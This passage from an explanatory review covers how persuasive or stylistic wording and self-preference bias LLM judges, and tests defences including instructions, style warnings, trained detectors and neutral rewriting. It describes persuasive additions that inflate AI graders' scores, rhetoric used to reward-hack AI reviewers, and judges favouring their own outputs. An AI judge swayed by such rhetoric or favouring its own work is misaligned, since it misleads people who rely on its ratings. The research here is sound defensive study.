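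The inflation was also small in absolute terms. Before any persuasion, the four judges gave the faulty solutions an average of 3.5 out of 5, so even the appeal to consistency added only about 0.1 points. The largest rise among these judges was 8.0%, when GPT-3.5-turbo's score went from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two kinds of persuasion raised the scores Qwen 2.5 14B gave by up to 10.6%. The smallest Llama model's score once rose from 3.07 to 4.69, but that was on the benchmark with only 40 questions.

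The judges gave solutions with deliberate errors an average score of 3.5 even without persuasive language, which suggests that leniency toward errors was a bigger problem than persuasion. Some of those points may have been deserved, because the prompt also asked about clarity and completeness. But even a perfect defence against persuasion would not have lowered the average below about 3.5.

The results are harder to apply to arguments for two reasons. The study had no control with a neutral sentence added, so part of the change may come from the extra text rather than its persuasiveness. The additions also make new claims, such as that an expert approves. An expert's approval doesn't affect whether a step in mathematics is correct, but it could count as a weak premise in an argument about bus lanes.

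In a separate test, Qwen 2.5 14B chose between two solutions, with persuasion added to only one. That solution's share of wins rose from 36% to as much as 42%. The other solution's wins hardly changed, so the extra wins came almost entirely from pairs the judge had previously called ties. This fits the earlier finding by Tripathi and colleagues that style matters most when a judge has little else to base its decision on.

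### General instructions

*Can You Trick the Grader?* tested two defences with one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, on one benchmark. The first was an instruction to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. It reduced the effect of some persuasive additions, such as appeals to consistency and pity, but did not work against others, such as appeals to identity and reciprocity. The second, asking the judge to reason step by step before grading, tended to make the score inflation worse because the judge often worked the persuasive language into its justification.

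This is weak evidence that instructions fail, because there was little bias to remove. Without any defence, none of the seven additions raised this judge's scores on this benchmark by more than 1.8%. Identity raised them by 0.7% and reciprocity by 0.5%, or about 0.02 points out of 5. With about 100 questions, changes that small could be due to chance in which questions were sampled.

Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, tested an instruction where the judge had more room to improve. They built sets of 500 questions in which a known bias pulls the judge toward a wrong answer, and told Llama 3.1 70B to avoid such biases. In one set, the right answer to a mathematics problem was just the final number, while the wrong answer came with a worked solution. The judge chose correctly 56.2% of the time without the instruction and 57.6% with it. In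 another set, each pair of answers came with a false claim that 90% of people preferred the worse one, and accuracy rose from 65.6% to 66.4% with the instruction.

The set closest to rhetorical bias used science questions. GPT-4o rewrote the right answer in a sad or frustrated tone and the wrong answers in a cheerful tone, without changing what they said. Accuracy was 86.1% without the instruction and 85.6% with it. The instruction had almost no effect on any of the three, even though it named the biases.

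There is less evidence from real arguments. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had language models debate policy questions and AI judges assess the debates using criteria that stressed evidence and logic over rhetorical style. The judges still disagreed with one another, and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates. Such criteria therefore don't guarantee reliable verdicts, though they may still have reduced rhetorical bias, which the experiment was not designed to measure.

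### Warnings about a particular text

A general instruction leaves the judge to find the rhetoric for itself. A more specific approach is to tell the judge which stylistic features a text has, so that it knows what to discount. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* compares both approaches on research ideas:

- In *style-aware reasoning*, the judge considers how style might influence it before it gives a score.
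- In *style warnings*, a strong general-purpose model reads each idea first. It names the style, estimates how far it is from neutral and tells the judge what not to reward.
- In the *trained detector*, a small model trained for the purpose writes the same kind of warning.

The judge reads the original text in every case. The table shows average scores across four general-purpose judges and the three background settings. Lower is better for the SBI (sensitivity to style), and higher is better for the SRR (recognising better substance) and the AWR (preferring a strong plain idea to a weak persuasive one).

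| Method | SBI | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Style-aware reasoning | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| Style warnings | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| Trained detector | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

Style-aware reasoning barely changed the averages, but its effect varied a lot between judges. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's SRR from 0.46 to 0.73, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's SRR from 0.80 to 0.75 and its AWR from 0.90 to 0.77. The benefit did not consistently increase with model size. DeepSeek-V3.2 is far larger than either Qwen model, and its SRR fell from 0.62 to 0.55.

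Even where the prompt succeeded, with Qwen3.5-27B, SBI worsened from 0.28 to 0.46. The prompt may simply have made this judge use a wider range of scores, so that differences in substance and in style both changed its scores more.

#### Why the warnings over-correct

Style warnings raised the AWR to 0.853, but a judge can score well on this metric without recognising weak ideas. In every AWR pair, the weak idea is the persuasive one, so a judge that marks down anything persuasive will get every pair right.

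This is probably what happened to Qwen3.5-4B. With the warnings, it had a perfect AWR of 1.00 in all three settings, but its SBI doubled from 0.64 to 1.28 and its SRR fell from 0.80 to 0.50. The warnings seem to have replaced a preference for persuasive writing with a larger penalty for it. The averages alone can't confirm this, because the SBI doesn't record the direction of a change.

In an argument judge, such a penalty would unfairly lower the scores of good arguments written in confident prose. Suppose a judge gives the well-supported bus-lane letter 7 for validity in plain wording and 8 in confident wording. If a warning lowers the confident version's score to 4, the judge goes from a one-point bias in favor of confident wording to a three-point bias against it.

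*Style Wins, Substance Loses* attributes the over-correction to noisy or overly strong warnings. Both explanations are plausible, since a model asked to describe a text's style may find exaggeration where there is none, and a judge that reads "this text is inflated" may take it as a criticism of the idea as well as the prose.

#### How the trained detector works

The detector is a version of Qwen3.5-4B that writes a short description of a text's style for the judge to read alongside the text. Its training has two stages. The detector first learns from example descriptions. Then a judge scores each idea twice, once with an ideal description of its style (the "teacher") and once with the detector's own description (the "student"). Each time, the judge produces a probability for every possible output. Training adjusts the detector, but not the judge, to reduce the gap between the two sets of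 probabilities:

loss = average of KL(P_teacher ‖ P_student)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The training is meant to give the detector's warnings the right effect on the scores. It should discourage over-correction, because a warning that is too strong would push the student's scores away from the teacher's.

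However, the second stage doesn't seem to matter much. With Qwen3.5-4B as the judge, a detector trained only on examples had an SBI of 0.406, an SRR of 0.893 and an AWR of 0.973. Adding the second stage changed these to 0.380, 0.890 and 0.953. Most of the improvement over ordinary warnings must therefore come from learning from examples.

Also, the detector reduced stylistic bias in only two of the four judges. The SBI fell for Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, but rose from 0.28 to 0.51 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-V3.2. All four judges got better at recognising substance, which was the main benefit.

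It is surprising that a description of style helps the judge so much in assessing substance. The description may keep style from distracting the judge. Alternatively, the detector may have learned to recognise the test's own variants. A single model wrote all of SciStyleBench's "hollow" and "flawed" ideas, so they may share features that the detector picked up on. Its descriptions could then indicate to the judge which ideas had been weakened.

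The paper does not rule this out. It reports 2,000 training pairs but does not describe a split that keeps the ideas or variant types in the test set out of the training set. The detector's results may therefore overstate how well it would work on arguments by other writers. A fairer test would be to train the detector on some styles and flaws, then test it on others in texts from a different source.

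Yang and colleagues trained a different kind of detector, which reads the judge's verdict, decides whether it is biased and explains why. The judge then reconsiders. An 8-billion-parameter detector raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 56.2% to 94.0% in the test with bare final answers, and from 86.1% to 90.0% in the test of tone. In the test with bare answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4% when the detector told it only whether its verdict was biased, and to 91.2% when the detector also gave its reasoning.

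This detector had a similar advantage, because its training covered the same four biases as the test. In the data with bare answers, the right answer was always the short one, which is an easy pattern to learn. The skill did transfer to some extent to a new subject with the same bias. The detector's training on length included no factual questions, but it raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on them from 71.2% to 79.6%.

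The detector is also slower and more expensive than an instruction. It took an average of 6.6 seconds and cost about a quarter of a US cent per item, which is acceptable for a few hundred essays but adds up over millions of judgments.

### Where prompting helped

Other kinds of prompt have produced larger gains. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine strategies with five judges that chose between pairs of chatbot answers. None of the strategies told the judge to ignore style. The main ones were:

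- reasoning step by step before the verdict
- scoring both answers against a rubric with five criteria
- judging each pair twice with the order swapped, and calling a tie if the verdicts disagree
- a combination of all three

On 400 pairs with human verdicts, the combined strategy helped some judges much more than others:

| Judge | Agreement with humans, simple prompt | Agreement, combined strategy |
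|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% |

The combined strategy needs two calls to the model instead of one. Each judgment cost about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini's judgments agreed slightly better with people's.

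These gains are weak evidence about rhetoric. "Style" in this study means the difference between markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and plain prose with the same content. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. Claude Sonnet 4's preference was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing markdown. Step-by-step reasoning lowered this to 0.49, but the combined strategy raised it to 0.73. A reduction in markdown bias therefore can't explain why Claude agreed with people far more often under the combined strategy.

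Soumik also used 200 pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, which is closer to a conflict between rhetoric and substance. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%, and the other judges gained between 0 and 4 points. The combined strategy lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points for three of the five judges. Order swapping probably caused this drop, because it turns inconsistent verdicts into ties, and a tie is always wrong when one answer is clearly better.

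The best result for an explicit instruction comes from hiring. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) gave each judge two summaries of the same candidate's résumé, one by a person and one by the judge itself. They measured self-preference as the judge's chance of choosing its own summary minus its chance of choosing the human one, after adjusting for features such as length and tone. GPT-4o's self-preference was 82%, so it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

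The instruction was for the judge to focus on quality and not to consider or guess whether a person or an AI had written the summary. Self-preference fell from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o, from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. These effects are much larger than those of any instruction in the other experiments, although even Llama would still choose its own summary about 65% of the time.

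### What separates the successes from the failures

The hiring study counts any movement toward an even split as a success, even though a judge that chose at random would have a self-preference of zero. It doesn't report whether the judges' choices became more accurate after the instruction. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, by contrast, the judge had to choose the right answer. An instruction may weaken a preference without giving the judge a better basis for its choice.

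In the hiring study, Xu and colleagues also tried having two small models with little self-preference vote alongside the main judge. GPT-4o's self-preference fell from 82% to 30%, but random votes could account for most of that drop. If the two small models had voted at random, they would have agreed with each other half the time and outvoted GPT-4o or made its vote unnecessary. GPT-4o would have decided only the other half of the cases, which would reduce the 82% to 41%.

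The type of bias probably matters too. Whether an AI wrote a summary is a single fact with no bearing on the candidate, so a judge can disregard it. Rhetoric is harder to set aside because it is often mixed with content. A judge told to ignore the rhetoric in "every serious economist knows the bus lanes are a triumph" has to decide whether to ignore the whole sentence or keep the claim that economists agree. Naming the bias doesn't settle that choice. It wasn't enough even for the simpler biases that Yang and colleagues tested.

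The effect of step-by-step reasoning also seems to depend on the kind of distraction. It reduced the preference for markdown in some judges but tended to increase the effect of persuasive additions. This may be because a judge can copy a claim like "an expert has checked this" into its reasoning, while bullet points add no claim to copy. The difference could also come from the models, since the judge that did worse, Qwen 2.5 14B, was fairly small.

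The newest judges in these experiments are Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and later models may follow such instructions better. An evaluator can easily test this by having the judge rate the five versions of each argument with and without the instruction. If the instruction makes the judge rate a sound argument lower in confident wording than in plain wording, the judge is penalising rhetoric instead of ignoring it. The flawed versions can't reveal this, because a low rating for a flawed argument is correct whether the judge found the flaw or only penalised the confident wording.

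## Rewriting arguments in a neutral style before judging

Neutral rewriting removes loaded phrases before the judge reads the argument, whereas an instruction to ignore rhetoric leaves them in. Most published tests of rewriting concern other problems, such as judges that favour their own text or misgrade untidy mathematics. Only one test changed the rhetoric in real arguments, and it did not measure validity.

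### The procedure

1. Choose a rewriter that is neither the judge nor the author of any of the arguments.
2. Delete names, bylines and other signs of who wrote the argument or where it appeared. Keep a credential if it serves as a premise, as in "I counted the cars myself for a year".
3. Fix one target style, one format and one length range for all arguments.
4. Give the rewriter a list of what to remove and what to keep.
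5. Rewrite every argument with the same prompt, each in a separate call. In a pair, rewrite both sides, even if one is already plain.
6. Show the judge only the rewrites, and keep the originals so that people can check them.

The rewriter processes both arguments in a pair, each in a separate call. If it rewrote only one, the two would still differ in style, and any distortion from the rewriting would affect only that argument. Separate calls prevent the rewriter from using a premise from one argument to improve the other.

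Plain paragraphs are the safest format. Soumik had two people compare the versions in 30 of the pairs that differed only in formatting. The people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. A rewriter that used bullet points for some arguments and prose for others could therefore add a new bias.

Length is harder to standardize, because a single word limit would make the rewriter pad an argument with two premises or cut material from one with eight. Setting a word range for each sentence, with one claim per sentence, lets the total length grow with the number of claims.

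The prompt that Mao and colleagues used to standardise students' mathematics is a good model for the list of what to keep. They told the rewriter to preserve every step, including errors and omissions, and not to correct or complete anything. They also withheld the problem, which makes it harder for the rewriter to work out the right answer and insert it. For arguments, the equivalent is to withhold the opposing argument and the judge's criteria.

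Two other instructions in that prompt would be risky for arguments. Replacing vague expressions with precise ones could turn "many experts" into "most experts", and using phrases such as "therefore" and "it follows that" can make two unrelated sentences look like an inference.

| Remove or replace | Keep |
|---|---|
| Praise, insults and mockery | Every premise, including false, weak and irrelevant ones |
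| Loaded words, if a plain word makes the same claim | The conclusion |
| Rhetorical questions (restate them as claims) | Numbers, dates and named sources |
| Repetition, and filler such as "let us be perfectly clear" | Words for how many and how certain, such as "most" and "probably" |
| Headings, bold type and bullet points | Gaps in the reasoning |

The rewriter keeps irrelevant premises because the judge should decide what is relevant. Removing them would make a bad argument look better than it is.

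A prompt that follows this list could read:

> Restate the text below in plain, unemotional sentences of up to 25 words, with one claim each. Keep the original order and use no headings or lists. Keep every claim, number, source and conclusion, even if it is false, weak or irrelevant. Keep words that express quantity or certainty. Do not correct the reasoning, fill gaps or add connecting words such as "therefore". Leave out praise, insults, repetition and phrases that make no claim. Return only the restated text.

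Rewriting adds little computation when the judge compares many arguments, because each argument needs only one rewrite. Ranking 50 arguments by comparing every pair takes 50 rewrites and 1,225 comparisons. However, a mistake in one rewrite affects all 49 comparisons involving that argument.

The rewrites are suitable only for rating validity. A judge that rates persuasiveness needs the original.

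### The bus-lane letter, rewritten

The table applies the procedure to the bus-lane letter and to an equally heated reply.

| Side | Original | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| For | Every serious economist knows the bus lanes are a triumph. Traffic on Main Street fell 12% in the year after they opened. Only someone who enjoys gridlock could deny that the lanes cut traffic. | All serious economists agree that the bus lanes are a great success. Traffic on Main Street fell 12% in the year after the lanes opened. The lanes cut traffic. |
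| Against | The geniuses at City Hall want applause for their precious bus lanes. A ring road opened that same spring! Traffic also fell 12% on streets that have never had a bus lane. The lanes did not cut traffic. Wake up! | City officials want credit for the bus lanes. A ring road opened in the same spring. Traffic also fell 12% on streets that have never had a bus lane. The lanes did not cut traffic. |

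The rewrite keeps the word "serious", although it is loaded, because dropping it would hide how hard the claim is to test. "Triumph" becomes "great success" because "success" alone would weaken the claim. The rewritten reply drops the sarcasm about City Hall but keeps the remark about wanting credit. When that remark is stated plainly, its irrelevance to traffic is easy to see.

The sentence about gridlock is the hardest to rewrite. It is more naturally read as a forceful way of stating the conclusion than as a literal claim about people who disagree, so the rewrite states the conclusion. Either this or the stronger claim "The lanes certainly cut traffic" is acceptable if the rewriter treats such exaggeration the same way on both sides.

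If the judge from the earlier example saw only this rewrite, its validity rating for the letter should drop from 7 to about 4.

### Rewriting to hide the author

The clearest figures come from experiments on whether judges favor their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* measures this self-preference as the percentage of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, minus the percentage in which a panel of outside models picks that answer. The judges compared answers to 500 everyday chatbot requests. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both models' answers in the same style, and the judges compared them again.

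| Judge | Shared style | Self-preference before | Self-preference after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

All four scores fell by roughly 30% to 60%, and none reached zero. Only the first drop is clearly larger than chance could explain, since a score based on 500 requests can easily be off by two points. That drop also came from a small model without the usual training to follow instructions, a model few people would choose as a judge.

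Neither shared style was neutral. This may not matter in a pairwise comparison, where any shared style reduces the differences between the two texts. If the judge scores each text alone, an attractive style might raise every score, so a plain style is safer.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried a much smaller edit. Before some comparisons, a separate model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The answers were to multiple-choice questions about long passages, and each came with a short reason. The judge compared its own answer with another model's, in pairs where exactly one was right. Self-preference is harmful when the judge picks its own wrong answer over the right one.

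This small change made the judges more willing to reject their own wrong answers. The table shows four of the nine judges.

| Judge | Correct when its own answer was wrong, before | After | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | −0.26% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | +2.34% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | +2.33% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | +0.05% |

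The last column also includes the pairs in which the judge's own answer was right. Six of the nine judges improved overall, but the changes ranged from +5.35% for Llama-3.1-8B to −2.80% for DeepSeek-V3. The edit seems to make a judge less likely to choose its own answer, whether or not that answer is right. DeepSeek-V3's own answer was right in 66% of its comparisons, so choosing it was usually correct.

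Mahbub and Feng argue that the edit works by making it harder for the judge to recognise its own writing. They asked judges which answer was their own and found that recognition correlated with harmful self-preference at 0.63. They also checked whether the edit had made the answers worse. Human annotators saw no difference in quality across 500 examples, and the same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer.

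Recognition doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, however. Mistral-Small-24B gained the most of the four judges in the table, but it identified its own answers only 8% of the time before the edit and 7% after. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so this judge nearly always attributed its own answers to the other model and can hardly have been favouring text it recognised.

#### When the judge does the rewriting

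When Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer so that both answers sounded like the judge, the judges became better at telling which answer was theirs, and harmful self-preference increased. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a difference of two words had helped and they thought removing all differences in style would help more.

Their explanation is that when style no longer distinguishes the answers, the judge favors the one that shares its belief. The judge had already answered the question itself and chosen, say, option B. When both answers are in its own style, it picks the one that also says B.

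To see how style and belief interact, Mahbub and Feng swapped the reasons attached to the judge's option and the competitor's option. The three stronger judges were more likely to choose the competitor's correct option when it came with a reason in their own words, but they usually kept their original choice. Style therefore still had some influence on these judges, but belief usually had more.

Shared belief explains why self-preference would persist without differences in style, but not why it would increase. It may increase because a judge paraphrasing an answer it disagrees with makes that answer less convincing, for example by leaving out a supporting detail. The human quality check covered the synonym edits but not these paraphrases. This possibility is a good reason to keep the judge and the rewriter separate.

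The result is not evidence against neutral rewriting itself, because that uses a third model to put both texts into a style belonging to neither, and Mahbub and Feng did not test edits to both answers. A smaller experiment on computer programs came a little closer by having an outside model restyle the judge's code without changing what it did. With Llama-3.3-70B as the judge and GPT-4o as the competitor, accuracy on pairs where the judge's own program was wrong rose from 39% to 50%. The experiment excluded the 2% of restyled programs that no longer gave the same output when run, a check that isn't possible for rewritten arguments.

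#### How much of this is self-preference

A judge model may pick its own wrong answer because it favors its own output or because the question is hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most measurements of self-preference fail to separate these two causes. A model that got a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it, including other models' answers.

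Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Each wrong answer competes against the same right one:

excess self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

Roytburg and colleagues applied this control to four earlier experiments, including the one by Mahbub and Feng. On the reading questions, Llama-4-Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B the difference was negative, so these judges preferred other models' mistakes to their own. Across all 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

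Some self-preference remains under the control. The control left out the two largest of Mahbub and Feng's five original judges, and Llama-4-Scout, the largest of the three it covered, was the only one with a positive difference. This fits Mahbub and Feng's finding that harmful self-preference occurs mainly in larger models. The 10.4% also can't be applied directly to the scores in *Beyond the Surface*, because those scores include errors that disfavour a judge's own answers as well as errors that favour them, so random errors partly cancel out.

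Roytburg and colleagues did not repeat their control with the edited answers, so the synonym edit may have reduced either true self-preference or more general errors. The gain in accuracy is useful in either case, but it is weak evidence that hiding the author's style makes a judge fairer.

When judging arguments, all of this matters only if the judge wrote one of the texts. Choosing a judge that wrote none of them is simpler than rewriting and can't damage an argument.

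### Standardising the format

In an experiment by Mao and colleagues, 89% of 72 badly graded mathematics answers remained badly graded after a rewrite. Eight of the new grades came within two points of the human grade, including two that matched it exactly. The experiment concerns format, since the students wrote informal, incomplete answers but were not trying to persuade anyone.

Most of the bad grades from the judge, Gemini 3 Pro, had causes that a change of format can't fix. Mao and colleagues examined 64 of them and found that the largest group, 41%, were disagreements about how heavily to penalise an error. In one case the human marker gave 2 points out of 14 and the judge gave 11. The judge had identified the algebra mistake but still awarded marks for the steps that followed from it. A rewrite that preserves the mistake wouldn't change how heavily the judge penalises it.

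The target style may also have made standardising less effective. The prompt specified a formal, textbook-like tone, which could make a wrong solution sound more authoritative than it did in the student's own words. This is only a guess, because the experiment didn't test a plainer style. The experiment also included only answers that the judge had already misgraded, so it doesn't measure how often standardising turns a correct grade into a wrong one.

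### Changing the emotion in real arguments

*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (Chen and Eger, 2025) comes closest to testing rhetoric. Its 250 test cases, in English and German, come from parliamentary debates, an online debate portal and a collection of arguments written for research. Each case starts with two arguments for the same side of a question, one likely to arouse emotion and one not. GPT-4o rephrased the first to make it less emotional and the second to make it more so. This produced three altered pairs for each case, in which the first argument, the second or both were changed.

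For each pair, five people and eleven language models said which argument was more convincing or called a tie. People's verdict on an altered pair matched their verdict on the original in about 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the collection, and the models' verdicts matched in about 48% to 68%.

When people's verdicts did change, the direction depended on the material. In the parliamentary debates, more emotion made an argument more convincing more often than it made it less convincing, by about 8 percentage points on average. On the debate portal, each happened in about 18% of cases. In the research collection, where many of the questions were factual, more emotion made arguments less convincing in 30% of cases and more convincing in 14%.

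Most of the models favoured emotion slightly more often than they penalised it, but this could depend on the prompt. When the prompt included a sample answer that mentioned logical fallacies, GPT-3.5-turbo and the smallest Qwen model penalised emotion more often than they favoured it.

These figures don't show how much neutral rewriting would reduce rhetorical bias. The judges rated convincingness, which emotion can legitimately change, not validity. There was also no control in which arguments were reworded without changing their emotional tone. All five people agreed on only about 10% of the pairs, so many verdicts might have changed after any rewording, or if people had read the same pair again.

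The results also combine adding emotion with removing it, and only removal resembles neutral rewriting. In the parliamentary debates, readers found the toned-down arguments clearly less emotional than the originals, but in the other two collections the difference was small. Chen and Eger asked GPT-4o for an argument "with the same stance for the same topic", which doesn't require it to keep every premise. In one of their examples, GPT-4o made an argument that sharks can get cancer more emotional but left out its best evidence, that scientists had already found cancer in sharks. Chen and Eger present this as a case where emotion made an argument less convincing, but the missing evidence could explain that just as well.

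### The missing test

A literature search found no experiment in which judges rated arguments of known validity before and after neutral rewriting. The two closest experiments each include part of this design.

In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges had to find the one step known to be wrong in a piece of reasoning. DeepSeek V4 Pro reworded the reasoning at that step in 285 records. GPT-4.1 found the error in 61.1% of the records before the rewording and 62.5% after it, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 58.6% and 58.9%. Both changes could be due to chance, but the uncertainty ranges make a loss of more than about 3 points unlikely. This is mildly encouraging, as it suggests that paraphrasing a flawed step doesn't usually hide the flaw. However, the rewording wasn't meant to remove rhetoric, and it changed only one step at a time.

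*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite claims that evidence either supports or refutes, for instance to improve the grammar or make the tone more cautious. A verifier estimates the probability that evidence supports each claim before and after the rewrite. The paper reports results for supported and refuted claims separately, which is worth copying because it shows whether a rewrite only makes the verifier more lenient. Making the tone more cautious isn't neutral rewriting, however, because it changes how much a claim asserts.

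The missing experiment would use sound arguments and their flawed twins, each in plain and in rhetorical wording as in the earlier test set, with people confirming which arguments are flawed. People, or a model other than the rewriter, should write the rhetoric, since a rewriter might find its own flourishes unusually easy to remove. Judges would then rate every version under four conditions:

- the original text
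- the original text with an instruction to ignore rhetoric
- a paraphrase by the rewriter that keeps the original style
- a neutral rewrite

The comparison includes the instruction because it requires less computation than rewriting. The paraphrase shows whether any benefit comes from neutral wording or just from passing the text through another model.

The flawed twins are essential, as some made-up validity ratings show:

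| Version | Original text | Neutral rewrite, if it works | Neutral rewrite, if it repairs flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, plain | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sound, rhetorical | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Flawed, plain | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Flawed, rhetorical | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Rhetoric no longer affects the ratings in either of the last two columns. In the last column, this is partly because the rewriter has made the flaws less visible, which has also shrunk the gap between sound and flawed arguments in plain wording from three points to one. If an experiment measured only the effect of rhetoric, both outcomes would look like complete successes.

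Such a trial need not be very large. If the benefit of rewriting varies between arguments with a standard deviation of 2 points on the 10-point scale, 400 arguments would be enough to estimate the average benefit to within about 0.2 points. Showing that the judge's overall accuracy improves would take more arguments, about 2,000 by the earlier estimate.

Including some real letters and speeches, with expert ratings of their reasoning, would also help, because the rhetoric in constructed examples is often a separate sentence that a rewriter can delete.

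## Checking what a neutral rewrite lost or added

A judge that reads only the neutral rewrite can't tell whether it matches the original. If the rewriter drops a premise or strengthens a claim, the judge rates a different argument from the one the author made. Someone has to compare the two texts, and the most important changes are often only a word or two long.

### Small edits that change an argument

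Take a version of the bus-lane letter with better evidence and a more careful conclusion:

> Every serious economist knows the bus lanes are a triumph. Traffic on Main Street fell 12% in the year after they opened. It stayed level on similar streets without bus lanes. The lanes probably cut traffic.

| Error | What the rewriter does | How the argument changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped premise | Leaves out the similar streets | Many other causes could now explain the fall |
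| Deleted hedge | Writes "The lanes cut traffic" | The same evidence has to support a stronger conclusion |
| Deleted appeal to experts | Leaves out the first sentence | Any support from the economists' agreement disappears |
| Added connective | Writes "As a result of the lanes, traffic on Main Street fell 12%" | A premise now contains the conclusion |

A careful judge would lower its validity rating after any of the first three errors and raise it after the added connective. Adding "as a result of the lanes" makes the conclusion follow strictly from the premise, although the writer has given no new evidence. Adding "therefore" before the last sentence is a less serious error, because it adds no fact about traffic.

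Deleting a hedge from a premise can also make an argument look better, because the premise then supports more. "Bus lanes cut traffic in most cases, so the lanes on Main Street cut traffic" is a reasonable argument but not a strictly valid one, because Main Street could be an exception. Without "in most cases", the premise covers every bus lane and the argument becomes strictly valid. Deleting a hedge from the conclusion instead makes the conclusion harder to support.

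These errors raise some ratings and lower others, so they can cancel out in an average. The rewrites may be inaccurate even if the average rating hardly changes.

### Whether "every serious economist knows" is a premise

A rewriter could mistake the first sentence of the letter for decoration and delete it. One way to decide whether a sentence is a premise is to ask whether the argument would be weaker if the sentence were false. If a survey found that most economists thought the lanes had failed, the letter would rightly be less convincing, so its first sentence is a premise. Filler such as "let us be perfectly clear" makes no claim that a survey or other evidence could undermine.

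The premise is weak, since economists could call the lanes a triumph because the buses now run on time, regardless of the effect on traffic. Even so, the judge should be the one to decide how much weight it gets.

Keeping the sentence is also risky. "All serious economists agree that the bus lanes are a great success" sounds like something from a report, so a judge might believe it more readily than the original boast. The rewriter could put "the writer claims that" in front of it, but would have to add the phrase to every other claim too. Otherwise, the judge might take it as a warning about this one.

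### How often rewriting changes the substance

The most direct figures come from a human check of SciStyleBench, the set of restyled research ideas. Two annotators compared 40 rewrites of each kind with their source texts. They recorded whether the substance was the same and whether the idea seemed equally good, and settled disagreements without seeing the judges' scores. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* reports these results:

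| Rewrite | Substance preserved | Perceived quality unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Plain | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| Wordier | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| More confident | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Grander | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Grand, novel and useful all at once | 87.5% | 82.5% |

The plain version is the closest to a neutral rewrite, and it did nearly as well as a simple paraphrase. Removing rhetoric may be safer than adding it, because a rewriter that has to make an idea sound grander could invent content to do so.

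However, the 95.0% comes from only 40 pairs, in which two plain rewrites failed. The true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, a range that includes both break-even rates from the earlier example (3% and 9%). The source texts were research ideas from conference papers, which probably contained less rhetoric than an angry letter, so the failure rate for such letters could be higher.

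*CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) studied how language models change real arguments when asked to improve them, using student essays and very short arguments in English and German. On average, the models shortened the essays by about 5% to 37% and lengthened the very short arguments by about 40%. Language models rated the revised texts as more persuasive and coherent than the originals.

The largest model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, mostly merged sentences. On average, it made between three and eight merges per essay but deleted less than one whole sentence. An evaluator who only checked that every sentence had a counterpart would find little wrong. Merging is risky because the rewriter has to choose a word to join the sentences. For example, joining "traffic fell 12%" and "the lanes opened last year" with "because" turns two facts into an argument's conclusion.

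Making a text more persuasive can be part of improving it, but not of neutralising it, so the study doesn't show that neutral rewriting has the same effect. It does show how a model may write by default if the prompt asks for a "clear" or "well-written" version, which is a good reason to keep the earlier prompt's ban on added connectives.

### Claims that look like style

It is often unclear whether a phrase belongs to an argument's style or its content. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests which kinds of wording sway judges. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each of 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in opposite directions on six dimensions. Five models then reviewed the resulting 4,200 manuscripts, which included further rewrites that combined the dimensions.

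The table shows the average change in the overall rating, on a 10-point scale, compared with the original paper.

| Dimension | Stronger version | Weaker version | Change, stronger | Change, weaker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
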